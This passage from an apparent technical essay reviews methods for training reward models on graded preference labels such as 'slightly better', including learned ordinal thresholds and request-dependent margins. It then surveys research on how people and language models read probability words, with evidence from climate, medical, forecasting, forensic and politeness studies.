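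Suppose 80% of people would prefer the first answer, and annotators can say "better" (1), "same" (0.5) or "worse" (0). The assumption holds if, for example, 60% of annotators say "better" and 40% say "same", because the labels then average 0.8. Their variance is 0.06, compared with 0.16 for plain choices between the two answers. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, when the assumption holds, finer labels never make a reward model more prone to fitting noise, according to a standard measure called Rademacher complexity.

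The assumption fails when annotators share a habit. If five labels from "better" to "worse" are scored 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and the same population is split 80 to 20, annotators who use only "better" and "worse" average 0.80. Cautious annotators with the same preferences, who use only "slightly better" and "slightly worse", average 0.65. Adding more annotators with the same habit doesn't help, because averaging cancels individual errors but not shared ones.

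Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer. This gives the phrase a definite number, but annotators would then have to predict other people's choices instead of reporting how strongly they prefer the answer themselves. They would also have to use the strongest label for any trivial correction that nearly everyone prefers, such as a fixed spelling mistake.

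In their experiments, finer labels produced more accurate reward models. One of the four conditions used exact population probabilities, which no annotator could supply. The experiments therefore show that finer labels help when the assumption holds, but not whether people's labels satisfy it.

### Learning the thresholds from data

Afsharrad and colleagues let training set the distances between labels. Their method, ordinal regression, uses six thresholds to divide the range of possible reward gaps into seven stretches. Three stretches belong to the labels favouring one answer, three to those favouring the other, and the middle one to pairs whose combined score is zero. The probability of a label is

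P(label) = σ(upper threshold − gap) − σ(lower threshold − gap)

With thresholds at 1, 3 and 5, mirrored on the negative side, the probabilities are:

| Gap | Other answer better | About the same | Slightly better | Better | Much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 46% | 22% | 4% | 1% |
| 2 | 5% | 22% | 46% | 22% | 5% |
| 4 | 1% | 4% | 22% | 46% | 27% |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed label. With these thresholds, training on a "slightly better" label moves the gap toward 2. Training adjusts the thresholds along with the reward model, so equal spacing is a possible result rather than an assumption.

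Like plain Bradley-Terry scores, the learned distances between thresholds measure how consistently people respond, which may differ from how much better they found an answer. The formula assumes a fixed amount of randomness in labelling, and two thresholds end up far apart when a wide range of gaps leads to the same label.

Learning the thresholds creates a problem when the reward model puts every training pair in the correct stretch. Multiplying all gaps and thresholds by the same number above 1 then always lowers the loss, so no finite values minimize it. In the example, a gap of 2 gives "slightly better" a probability of 46%. Doubling everything raises this to 76%, and multiplying by five raises it to 99%. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore add a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. When they left it out, the thresholds kept growing throughout training.

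The penalty reintroduces some of the hand-tuning that the method was meant to remove. Because it squares the thresholds, it most strongly shrinks the outermost one, where "much better" begins. The learned spacing therefore depends partly on λ, which the researchers set between 0.1 and 5 depending on the model and dataset.

They compared the method with the three heuristics on two datasets, three base models and two benchmarks. The last column shows the version with mirrored thresholds, which usually did best among their own methods.

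| Benchmark | Data | Base model | Margin | Scaled | Soft labels | Learned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | HelpSteer2 | Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
| RewardBench | HelpSteer2 | Mistral | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| RewardBench | HelpSteer2 | Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| RewardBench | HelpSteer3 | Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| RewardBench | HelpSteer3 | Mistral | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
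| RewardBench | HelpSteer3 | Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |
| RM-Bench | HelpSteer2 | Llama | 65.7 | 62.1 | 58.8 | 65.1 |
| RM-Bench | HelpSteer2 | Mistral | 60.7 | 63.0 | 53.5 | 64.7 |
| RM-Bench | HelpSteer2 | Zephyr | 62.5 | 60.5 | 62.7 | 63.7 |
| RM-Bench | HelpSteer3 | Llama | 65.0 | 67.3 | 67.1 | 67.6 |
| RM-Bench | HelpSteer3 | Mistral | 62.0 | 58.4 | 58.3 | 60.1 |
| RM-Bench | HelpSteer3 | Zephyr | 60.9 | 60.7 | 58.7 | 61.5 |

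Learned thresholds came first in seven of the twelve settings, but by one point or less in four of those seven. Margins came first in two, both on RM-Bench. Every figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

The table only partly supports NVIDIA's preference for the scaled loss. It beat the margin loss in five of six settings on RewardBench but in only two of six on RM-Bench, the benchmark the HelpSteer3 paper recommends.

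### Error sizes, predicted labels and shifted labels

Benchmark accuracy does not measure how strongly a model prefers one answer to another, so Afsharrad and colleagues ran further tests. They first looked at RewardBench pairs that a model ranked the wrong way round. A plain Bradley-Terry model made 433 such errors, with an average gap of 3.827 in favour of the worse answer. The model with learned thresholds made 282, with an average gap of 0.501. The researchers describe the smaller gap as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors.

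The drop in the number of errors is meaningful, but the two averages are on different scales. Plain Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed range, and the best HelpSteer2 reward model scored RewardBench answers from −33.5 to 2.7. The penalty on thresholds keeps the other model's scores small. Multiplying every score of the plain model by 0.13 would also cut its average error by 87%, without changing any rankings. A fair comparison would divide each model's errors by the typical score gap between answers it ranks correctly.

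Another test measured how well the model predicts the label itself. The accuracies differ noticeably across the paper because they come from different data.

| Data | Exact label | Within one level |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, training pairs | 60.2% | 95.7% |
| HelpSteer2, 448 test pairs | 29.7% | 72.5% |
| HelpSteer3, validation pairs | about 55% | about 85% |

The 29.7% in the paper's main table and the 55% in its Appendix H are therefore compatible. HelpSteer3 has over four times as many pairs, which may explain part of the difference.

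For comparison, the researchers fitted thresholds to already trained margin, scaled and soft-label models. The best results on the HelpSteer2 test pairs were 16.1% exact and 48.7% within one level. But about 22% of HelpSteer2 pairs have a combined score of zero and another 33% are "slightly better" in one direction or the other, so always predicting "about the same" would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one level about 55% of the time. The fitted models are a weak standard of comparison because they do worse than this simple guess, which learned thresholds beat.

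Afsharrad and colleagues also trained on altered labels, to imitate annotators who consistently overstate or understate their preferences. Even when they moved every label by one level, the RewardBench average was 84.6, compared with 84.3 with the original labels. They conclude that the learned thresholds "absorb systematic biases".

The procedure in Appendix J moved each label up or down one level at random, with equal probability, so a "better" became "slightly better" about as often as it became "much better". An annotator who consistently understates preferences would instead move nearly all labels towards the middle. The procedure also never reversed a winner, since a "slightly better" moved down one level becomes a tie. The test therefore shows that the method tolerates random inaccuracy in strength, but not how it handles a consistent bias or annotators who differ from one another.

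### Margins that depend on the request

People may also apply the same labels with more certainty to some requests than to others. Khorasani and colleagues keep equally spaced margins for the three labels and add a scale q for each request. In the version that worked best, DPO replaces the gap with (gap − margin) / q. A larger q reduces the effect of a pair whose gap is near its margin, so unclear requests can have less influence on training.

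The data can't determine q separately for each request, because with only one comparison, a larger gap and a larger scale can produce the same result. Khorasani and colleagues worked out when several comparisons would be enough to determine q and found that 12 of HelpSteer3's 22,756 requests met that condition. They therefore trained a small network to predict q from features of the request. They don't claim that q measures annotators' uncertainty.

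They compared the resulting language models with one trained by plain DPO, using 800 requests and a separate reward model as the judge. Some versions also divided each answer's score by its length.

| Method | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|
| Margins | 54.8% |
| Margins and request scale | 55.8% |
| Margins and length correction | 56.6% |
| Margins, request scale and length correction | 65.3% |
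| SimPO, which corrects for length and ignores strength labels | 58.9% |

The full combination clearly did best. Margins alone contributed little, and SimPO did better than margins with a length correction. The experiment supports the request scale more than it supports equal distances between labels.

### One set of thresholds for everyone

Afsharrad and colleagues learn a single set of thresholds, and Khorasani and colleagues use a single set of margins. Neither group fits anything to individual annotators.

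Shared thresholds, unlike fixed margins, can adjust to a change that affects all annotators. If everyone becomes more cautious and starts to say "better" at a strength of 2 instead of 1, the learned threshold can move from 1 to 2 while the reward gaps stay the same.

Annotators can also differ in how strong a preference must be before they call an answer "better". Suppose annotator A uses the word from a strength of 1 and annotator B from 2. A shared threshold would then settle near 1.5. When both have a preference of 1.2, A's "better" pulls the reward model's gap between the answers above 1.5, and B's "slightly better" pulls it below. If the two judge a similar mix of answers, these errors largely cancel out and behave like noise. If A mostly judges code and B mostly judges essays, the reward model learns larger gaps for code, and moving the shared threshold can't correct both errors. HelpSteer3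 has this structure, because one company labelled the multilingual subset and another labelled the rest. No one has tested whether differences in how the companies use the labels affected the gaps its reward models learned.

In principle, ordinal regression could give each annotator their own thresholds. As in the earlier example, this would require a record of who gave each label and some pairs that several annotators judged. HelpSteer3 also has little data per person, since its 40,476 pairs, with three to five judgments each, come to roughly 20 to 30 judgments per annotator. Estimates for individuals would have to depend heavily on the group average, while separate thresholds for each company would need much less data. NVIDIA's filter makes either approach harder because it discards the outlying judgments that would best reveal someone with unusual thresholds.

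## Probability words: how far readers differ on one phrase

HelpSteer's annotators may have meant different things by "better", but nobody can check this directly because there is no separate record of how strong their preferences were. Words such as "likely" and "rare" are easier to check because they stand for probabilities. A researcher can ask readers what probability they take each word to mean, then compare the answers with each other or with the probability the writer meant. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1960s. These experiments concern probability, so applying their results to preference labels is an inference.

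In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%, but their written advice to President Kennedy gave the plan "a fair chance of success" (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*). The general who wrote the phrase expected readers to understand "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable.

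### Readers of climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives its probability phrases official meanings. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the phrases that way. They showed 223 people from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, readers gave their best estimate of the intended probability, and the lowest and highest values they thought consistent with the sentence. Some readers saw only the phrase, some could also open a table of official meanings, and the rest saw a numerical range printed beside each phrase.

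| Phrase | Official meaning | Median estimate, no numbers in the sentence | Median estimate, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Individual readers varied widely around the medians. A quarter of them put "very likely" below 70%. But each reader gave fairly similar numbers for the same phrase in different sentences. Annotators A and B fit this pattern, since their thresholds differ but stay fixed. This consistency has only been shown within one session, which most people finished in under 45 minutes.

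Many readers also put the phrases in the wrong order, for instance by giving "likely" a higher number than "very likely". When the sentence contained no numbers, 64% of people did this at least once, compared with 50% when it included numbers. These reversals are a more serious problem for a decoder than shifted thresholds, because no set of thresholds can correct for a change in the order of the phrases.

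Some of the reversals may come from how the sentences were worded. To get enough examples of the negative phrases, the researchers rewrote four statements, and three of the rewritten versions contain double negatives, such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". A reader who misses the second negative will give a high number for a phrase that means a low one. This could also help explain why the median for "very unlikely" was no lower than the median for "unlikely".

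### The same kind of words in medicine

*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of laypeople that together covered 145 probability terms. It pooled the results for terms that at least three studies had measured in enough detail.

| Term | Pooled average | Lowest and highest individual answers |
|---|---|---|
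| rare | 10% | 0–80% |
| unlikely | 18% | 0–85% |
| common | 59% | 10–100% |
| very common | 60% | 5–100% |
| probable | 70% | 20–100% |
| very likely | 84% | 20–100% |

The ranges overlap so much that one patient can assign "rare" a higher probability than another assigns "common". But the ranges exaggerate the usual disagreement, since a single careless answer can set either end. Group averages are steadier, but they also vary, from 7 to 21% for "rare" and from 34 to 71% for "common".

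The pooled average for "very common" was only about one percentage point higher than for "common". This doesn't prove that readers ignore "very", because the two averages come from different studies and the one for "very common" is uncertain (its 95% interval runs from 42 to 78%). But the result does show that a developer can't assume "very" strengthens a term by a fixed amount.

The official definitions of frequency words on European drug labels differ from ordinary usage. The European Commission reserves "rare" for side effects that occur in 0.01 to 0.1% of cases, but laypeople on average take it to mean about 10%. "Common" officially means 1 to 10%, and people read it as 59%. In two studies with 1,053 participants in total, about 70% of answers fell outside the official range. Annotation guidelines can create the same mismatch, as in NVIDIA's rule that the shorter of two equal answers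 is "slightly better".

### Why one word gets different numbers

Readers tend to interpret extreme phrases as closer to the middle of the scale than intended. They did this with "very likely" and "very unlikely" in the climate experiment, and Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, reports the same pattern in every sample of a later multi-country survey. Random error probably explains part of it. If the intended probability is 95%, a reader can overestimate it by at most 5 points but underestimate it by as much as 95, so even random errors move the average toward the middle.

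Readers pull only some phrases toward 50%. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019, *Verbal probabilities*) tested wording from US intelligence reports and found that people read "likely" as 73% on average and "unlikely" as 29%. Both are further from 50% than the midpoints of the official ranges. Moving all readings away from 50% by a fixed amount would therefore correct the strongest phrases but make the moderate ones less accurate.

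The number people assign to a probability word also depends on the event it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a 2025 review of how language models express doubt, summarises two such effects from earlier experiments. People give the same word a higher number when it describes a common event, because they mix in what they know about the event's base rate, or how often it happens in general. When researchers hold the base rate constant, people also give the word a higher number for a more severe outcome.

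The health review seems to contradict the second effect. Its pooled averages for "rare" are 10% for severe events and 14% for mild ones, and for "common" they are 43% and 51%. But severe side effects are usually less frequent than mild ones, and the review did not hold base rates constant, so the first effect may have outweighed the second. The difference for "rare" is also small compared with its uncertainty.

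If preference labels behave similarly, this is a further reason to doubt margins shared across tasks, such as Llama 2's.

### Lookup tables, tooltips and numbers beside the word

Wintle and colleagues compared ways of telling readers what a phrase officially means. Their 924 participants, about half of them Australian, read eight statements from US intelligence reports. One group saw only the phrases. A second could click for a table of definitions, a third could hover over a phrase to see its range in a tooltip, and a fourth saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

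The main measure was the overlap between a participant's range and the official one. If someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15%, and the official range is 5 to 20%, the two share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. Readers can score lower on this measure because they are more precise than the definition. Someone who answers 10 to 15% is within the official range but scores 33%. Measuring the share of best estimates that fall inside the official range avoids this problem.

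| Measure | Phrase only | Lookup table | Tooltip | Numbers in brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap with the official range | 32% | 39% | 40% | 66% |
| Best estimates inside the official range | 59% | 64% | 65% | 82% |

Only the brackets made a large difference. They also substantially reduced the spread between readers, most of all for "very unlikely" and "very likely".

The table and the tooltip failed mainly because people didn't use them. Fewer than half of the participants opened the table, and those who did opened it for an average of two of the eight statements. Just under half reported using the tooltip, typically for four or five statements. Among people who used the aids, overlap rose to 44% with the table and 49% with the tooltip. These people may have been more careful readers to begin with, so some of the increase may not be due to the aids.

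Participants could copy the range shown in brackets next to the phrase, so the experiment doesn't show that their own understanding of the phrase changed. Surprisingly, 18% of best estimates still fell outside that range.

The climate experiments found smaller gains. In 2009, adding numbers to the sentence lowered the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. It also narrowed the range of values each reader would accept for a phrase, which fell from 26 points to 16 for "very likely". Showing some readers narrower ranges than the official ones reduced the spread between people by a further 7% on average. The lookup table had reduced the spread only slightly.

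Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) describes how Budescu's group repeated the test in 2012 with a nationally representative sample of Americans. Wintle and colleagues report that 21% of best estimates fell inside the official range with no guide, 19% with the table and 30% with numbers in the text. These figures may be low partly because the panel's ranges overlap. Few readers would guess that "likely" officially covers everything above 66%, including the part above 90% that also counts as "very likely".

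Another remedy is to change the definitions to fit the readers. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, observe that organisations' official word lists vary greatly and that few have been tested on readers. The group took the numbers that Americans attach to four phrases in daily life and set the boundaries of each phrase's range to best match this usage. About 40% of British and Australian readings fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones. Some of this gain is automatic, because the new ranges for the extreme phrases are wider.

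Afsharrad and colleagues' learned thresholds rest on a similar idea. The 40% figure suggests a limit to that idea, since even boundaries fitted to real usage left most readings outside them.

### What coarse labels cost

Disagreement between readers is error in the sense used earlier. Friedman and colleagues measured the loss from shared labels using 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people in a tournament on world politics that ran from 2011 to 2015. The forecasters gave percentages, such as the chance that a candidate would win an election, and the researchers later learned the outcomes.

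They scored each forecast with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't. They then replaced each percentage with the midpoint of the range that a verbal label would cover and scored the forecasts again. The table shows how much the average score worsened.

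| Forecasters | Seven official phrases | Seven equal ranges | Three ranges | Two ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The three-range vocabulary corresponds to low, moderate and high confidence. The two-range vocabulary corresponds to phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that something is probably true. Superforecasters, the top 2% of performers in each year, could on average reliably use about 11 ranges, more than any of these vocabularies offers.

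The superforecasters' percentage losses look large partly because their original scores were low. If a superforecaster says 98% and the event happens, the score is 0.0004. With two ranges, the forecast becomes 75% and the score 0.0625, more than 150 times as high. With seven equal ranges, the forecast becomes about 93% and the score is about 13 times as high. The official phrases have a narrow range at each end, so the forecast becomes roughly 97% and the score only about doubles. With the same number of labels, better-placed thresholds cut the superforecasters' average loss from 40% to 6%.

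Coarse labels occasionally help. When the researchers rounded non-superforecasters' most extreme forecasts into seven equal ranges, the typical score improved slightly, probably because some of those forecasters had been overconfident.

Friedman and colleagues did the rounding themselves and gave each label exactly one meaning, so their figures measure only the accuracy lost by rounding, not errors in choosing or interpreting a phrase. A rough calculation suggests that misinterpretation reduces accuracy more. If a forecaster's probabilities are accurate, a reader who takes p to be q adds (p − q)² to the expected Brier score. "Likely" officially covers 55 to 80%, and replacing probabilities spread evenly over that range with its midpoint adds 0.005 on average. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, best estimates for "likely" had a standard deviation of 13 points. A spread of that size around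 the correct value adds 0.017, about three times as much as rounding. For "unlikely", the standard deviation was 21 points, which adds 0.043.

For preference data, this suggests that using a handful of labels instead of two preserves much more information, but that adding more helps little unless annotators also agree on what the labels mean. It also suggests that coarse labels lose the most information from the most discerning annotators. Llama 3's filter is at the coarse end of this range.

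### How language models read the words

A language model that reads feedback also has to interpret probability words, and researchers have tested several generations of models on this. In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) compared the numbers that models and 123 people assigned to 17 phrases. Of the two older OpenAI models tested, GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 phrases and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median for "likely" was 15 points from the human median, although the medians for "almost certain" and "about even" matched. GPT-3.5 was generally closer to people than the more capable GPT-4.

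They also tested encoding by giving GPT-4 a set of 20 measurements and asking it to choose the phrase that best described the chance of the next one falling in a given range. Its choices were better than random but far from fully consistent.

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) had 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 probability expressions. Each model did this ten times per expression, without any surrounding sentence. The researchers compared the averages with pooled results from 20 studies of people.

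The models' averages followed the human ones closely and kept the expressions in the same order. The largest difference was for "possible", which models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. People split over this word, some reading it as close to zero and others as close to 50%. Apart from fixed points such as "impossible" and "even chance", models gave higher numbers than people did. The gap was about two points larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but this could be due to chance.

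These results may not mean that models have improved since 2024. Tang and colleagues placed the phrases in short contexts and tested for any significant difference from people, while Petridis and colleagues used the words alone and looked at how closely the averages matched. A model's averages can be close to people's overall and still differ detectably on most phrases.

Asking a model to explain its number usually made its answers more consistent, but it made different models disagree more. Sometimes the explanation went badly wrong. When asked about "almost certain", one model instead estimated how likely the prompt's text was to appear in ordinary writing and answered 1%.

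Petridis and colleagues also tested encoding and decoding together. They gave a model a number, asked for a phrase that described it, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase stood for. The error is the distance between the two numbers. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25. A model that returns only k different numbers will have an average error of at least 25/k, however consistently it uses them.

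| Model | Different numbers returned (k) | Lowest possible error (25/k) | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

Four of the 19 models, all small, did worse than always answering 50, and Mistral 7B's results were indistinguishable from chance. Even among the best models, limited vocabulary accounts for less than half of the error, except in GPT-5.4, where it accounts for slightly more than half. The rest comes from choosing phrases poorly or from reading them differently from how the model had used them.

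A model can have a low error on this test and still misread people. If it called 40% "likely" and then read "likely" as 40%, its error would be zero, but it would misread a person who used the word for 70%. In training on written feedback, a person usually chooses the phrase and the model interprets it, so it matters more that the model agrees with people than that it is consistent with itself.

A model's own beliefs can also affect how it interprets a probability phrase. Petridis and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Belem and colleagues in which models gave the same phrase a higher probability when they believed the statement it described. The effect was much larger than in people. A model might similarly shift its reading of "slightly better" toward its own view of the two answers, though the experiment didn't test preferences.

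Some developers assign numbers to probability phrases in advance instead of relying on the model's interpretation. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches a model's confidence to phrases using average human readings of 35 expressions. This makes the model's choice of words predictable, but a particular reader may understand a phrase differently from the average.

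### From "likely" to "slightly better"

The most useful finding for preference labels is probably that readers differ from each other but are each fairly consistent. If annotators behave the same way, the case for giving each of them their own thresholds is stronger. The results on remedies suggest showing a label's definition next to the button that annotators click, since one in a separate guideline is like the lookup table that most people never opened. Training may not be enough, because Wintle and colleagues cite a study in which weather forecasters who had learned official numbers for their phrases still varied as much as other people when the context changed.

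Choosing a number to print beside a preference label is harder than printing "55–80%" beside "likely." Probability has an agreed scale, and forecasts can later be checked against events, but preference strength has no agreed unit, and no later event shows how much better one answer was. Liu and colleagues define "slightly better" as 75%, which would fit beside the button but measures agreement rather than strength. Whitfill and Slocum's dollar amounts come closer to measuring strength, but they depend on how much money means to the annotator.

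The pull toward the middle may also take a different form with preference labels. Probabilities stop at 0 and 100%, which limits errors in one direction, but the strength of a preference has no natural maximum. Most of these experiments also measure how people read a phrase someone else chose, whereas annotators choose the phrase themselves. People who read "likely" differently might still use it in similar situations, and people who read it the same way might use it in different ones.

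Unlike "likely", "slightly better" is a comparison. Petridis and colleagues point out that "more likely" could describe a rise from 10 to 15% or from 40 to 90%, and leave phrases such as "slightly more probable" for future work. What counts as a slight improvement may depend on how good the answers already are, so annotators could disagree about "slightly better" even more than readers disagree about "likely".

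## Weak support read as opposition

Some people become less confident in a conclusion after reading weak evidence for it. Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman named this the weak evidence effect in 2011. They asked people how likely it was that hybrid and electric cars would make up a fifth of the US fleet by 2025. According to a summary of the paper, *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, people who first read a sentence of weak supporting evidence gave lower estimates than people who didn't. Yet others who saw that sentence alone rated it as evidence in favour. The effect also appeared when participants chose between a certain $10 and a bet that paid $30 if a prediction came true (Brown University, 2011). Those who had read weak evidence for the prediction were less willing to bet on it.

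These experiments used facts as evidence. Martire, Kemp and colleagues tested whether a phrase describing the strength of evidence can have the same effect.

### What the evidence should do to belief

Forensic scientists often express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the evidence if the prosecution's account is true, divided by its probability if the account is false. Readers should multiply their odds of guilt by this ratio:

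odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

A reader who thinks guilt is 50% likely has odds of 1 to 1. A likelihood ratio of 4.5 raises them to 4.5 to 1, which is a probability of 4.5 / 5.5, or 82%.

| Belief in guilt before | Odds before | Odds after a ratio of 4.5 | Belief in guilt after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 50% | 1 | 4.5 | 82% |
| 90% | 9 | 40.5 | 98% |

Any ratio above 1 should raise belief in guilt, whatever the reader thought before.

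### "Weak or limited" support for guilt

In *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013) gave 494 students and online workers a summary of a larceny trial that included expert evidence against the accused. The evidence had low, moderate or high strength, and the expert expressed that strength as a number or a phrase. Perkins, in *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, lists the pairs: 4.5 was "weak or limited" support, 450 was "moderately strong" and 495,000 was "very strong". The phrases came from a scale recommended by a British and Irish association of forensic scientists.

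Readers who saw the number 4.5 became slightly more convinced of guilt. Most of those who saw "weak or limited" became less convinced.

Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, compare such results using the effective likelihood ratio, a reader's odds after the evidence divided by the odds before. A reader who moves from 50% to 40% has an effective ratio of 0.67, although the expert meant 4.5. For "weak or limited" support for guilt, the median effective ratio was below 1, so at least half of these readers moved in the wrong direction.

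The second experiment, with 411 participants, also included evidence in favour of the accused. "Weak or limited" support for guilt again lowered belief in guilt, but the same phrase applied to innocence did not raise belief in guilt, so the word "weak" can't fully explain the drop.

Readers also gave strong evidence much less weight than it warranted. In the first experiment, they responded no more strongly to a ratio of 495,000 than to one of 450. Across the studies that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, the median effective ratio for a stated ratio of one million was often below 10.

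### Four ways to present the same strength

In 2014 Martire and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 404 participants, using fingerprint evidence in a burglary trial. One group saw only the phrase, and a second saw it with the full verbal scale and the numbers each phrase stood for. A third group saw a cross on a line running from one hypothesis to the other, with "Neutral" in the middle. The fourth group saw only a number.

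| Presentation of weak evidence | Readers who moved in the wrong direction |
|---|---|
| Phrase alone | 64% |
| Cross just past the middle of the line | 38% |
| Phrase with the full scale | 32% |
| Number | 13% |

The four formats and two strengths made eight groups, probably with about 50 people in each. The difference between 64% and 13% is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 38% and 32% could easily be.

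Eldridge (2019), in *Juror comprehension of forensic expert testimony*, criticises the comparison because the formats did not show the same range of possible strengths. Participants also had to state how many times more likely guilt was than innocence, which is hard for people who are uncomfortable with numbers. The question may have favoured the numerical group, since the answer took almost the same form as the expert's statement. Morrison and colleagues add that the questions were about guilt, while the expert's ratio concerned only the source of the print. A reader could accept that the print was probably the suspect's and still have other doubts about guilt.

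No one outside Martire's group has clearly replicated the result for "weak or limited". Morrison and colleagues, who include Martire, reviewed 17 papers that presented numerical likelihood ratios, and only the papers from 2013 and 2014 used the phrase. Two later studies found that small proportions of readers shifted their judgments in the wrong direction, possibly because some participants weren't paying attention. But these studies didn't test the same condition, because their weakest evidence had likelihood ratios of 100 and 30.

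### Expecting something stronger

Eldridge compares a verdict to a set of scales, where adding a small stone to the prosecution's side can't tip them toward the defence. This is correct if readers consider only the evidence, but they may also ask why the speaker had nothing better to offer.

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins tested this explanation with a game in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021). A judge must decide whether the average length of five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches, is above 5 inches. One contestant, who wins if the judge says "longer", may show the judge one stick. If the contestant shows a 6-inch stick picked at random, the other four should average about 5 inches. The overall average would then be (6 + 4 × 5) / 5 = 5.2, which supports "longer". But if the 6-inch stick is the longest, the others must lie between 1 and 6 inches and should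 average about 3.5. That lowers the overall average to (6 + 4 × 3.5) / 5 = 4, which supports "shorter".

Of the 723 participants, 67% expected a contestant to show the strongest evidence. When people in this group saw a weak stick, their belief in the contestant's side averaged 34.7 on a slider where 50 was neutral. Among those who did not expect the strongest evidence, the average was 50.1.

The researchers measured these expectations but did not manipulate them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as attention. Under a rival theory, people compare evidence with a minimum acceptable strength and count anything below it as evidence against. Barnett and colleagues' model fitted the data only slightly better, scoring −16.4 against −13.3 on a measure where lower is better, and each score had a standard error above 9. The difference between the groups is stronger evidence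 for their explanation, because the rival theory does not predict it.

Expectations could also explain why only evidence of guilt backfired in Martire and colleagues' second experiment. Readers may expect strong evidence when an expert testifies against the accused, but expect less when the evidence points to innocence. Martire and colleagues also favour an explanation based on expectations.

Faint praise may work in the same way. Barnett and colleagues cite a model by Harris, Corner and Hahn in which "James has very good handwriting" counts against James if the speaker would be expected to know about his more important qualities but doesn't mention any. The remark implies nothing bad if the speaker has seen only James's handwriting.

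### Phrases that point up or down

Wording can also affect which outcome a reader thinks about. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) contrasts "it is possible", which draws attention to an event happening, with "it is doubtful", which draws attention to it not happening. Teigen, who studied this property with Brun, calls it directionality. It also applies to quantities. A group of 150 people can be described as "more than 100", which suggests a crowd, or as "less than 200", which suggests a shortfall.

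In "weak support", the word "support" draws attention to the evidence, while "weak" draws attention to what is missing. This directionality can't explain why 38% of readers who saw only a cross on a line moved in the wrong direction. Readers' expectations explain that result better, because the line had plenty of room for a stronger mark. But expectations alone don't explain why showing the full scale halved the error for the phrase. The scale may have helped by showing that "weak or limited" was still on the prosecution's side.

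Eldridge describes a proposal by Marquis and colleagues that forensic reports first state which hypothesis the evidence supports and then, in a separate sentence, how strongly it does. This should remove doubt about the direction of support, though no one had tested it on jurors when Eldridge wrote.

### Why speakers soften criticism

Speakers sometimes choose a mild phrase even when their opinion is not mild. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) examines how people choose between "terrible", "bad", "good", "amazing" and their negations. First, 51 people judged which phrases fitted performances worth zero, one, two or three hearts. "Good" fitted two and three hearts. "Not terrible" also fitted both and, to some extent, one heart.

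Another 202 people chose what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's poem. Each person saw every combination of the four ratings and three goals, which were to be informative, kind, or both. For bad performances, people used negation most when the speaker wanted to be both informative and kind. They favoured phrases such as "it wasn't terrible" for a poem rated zero hearts, even though the phrase does not literally fit that rating.

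The researchers explained these choices with a model in which speakers prefer phrases with a high value of

w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression − length

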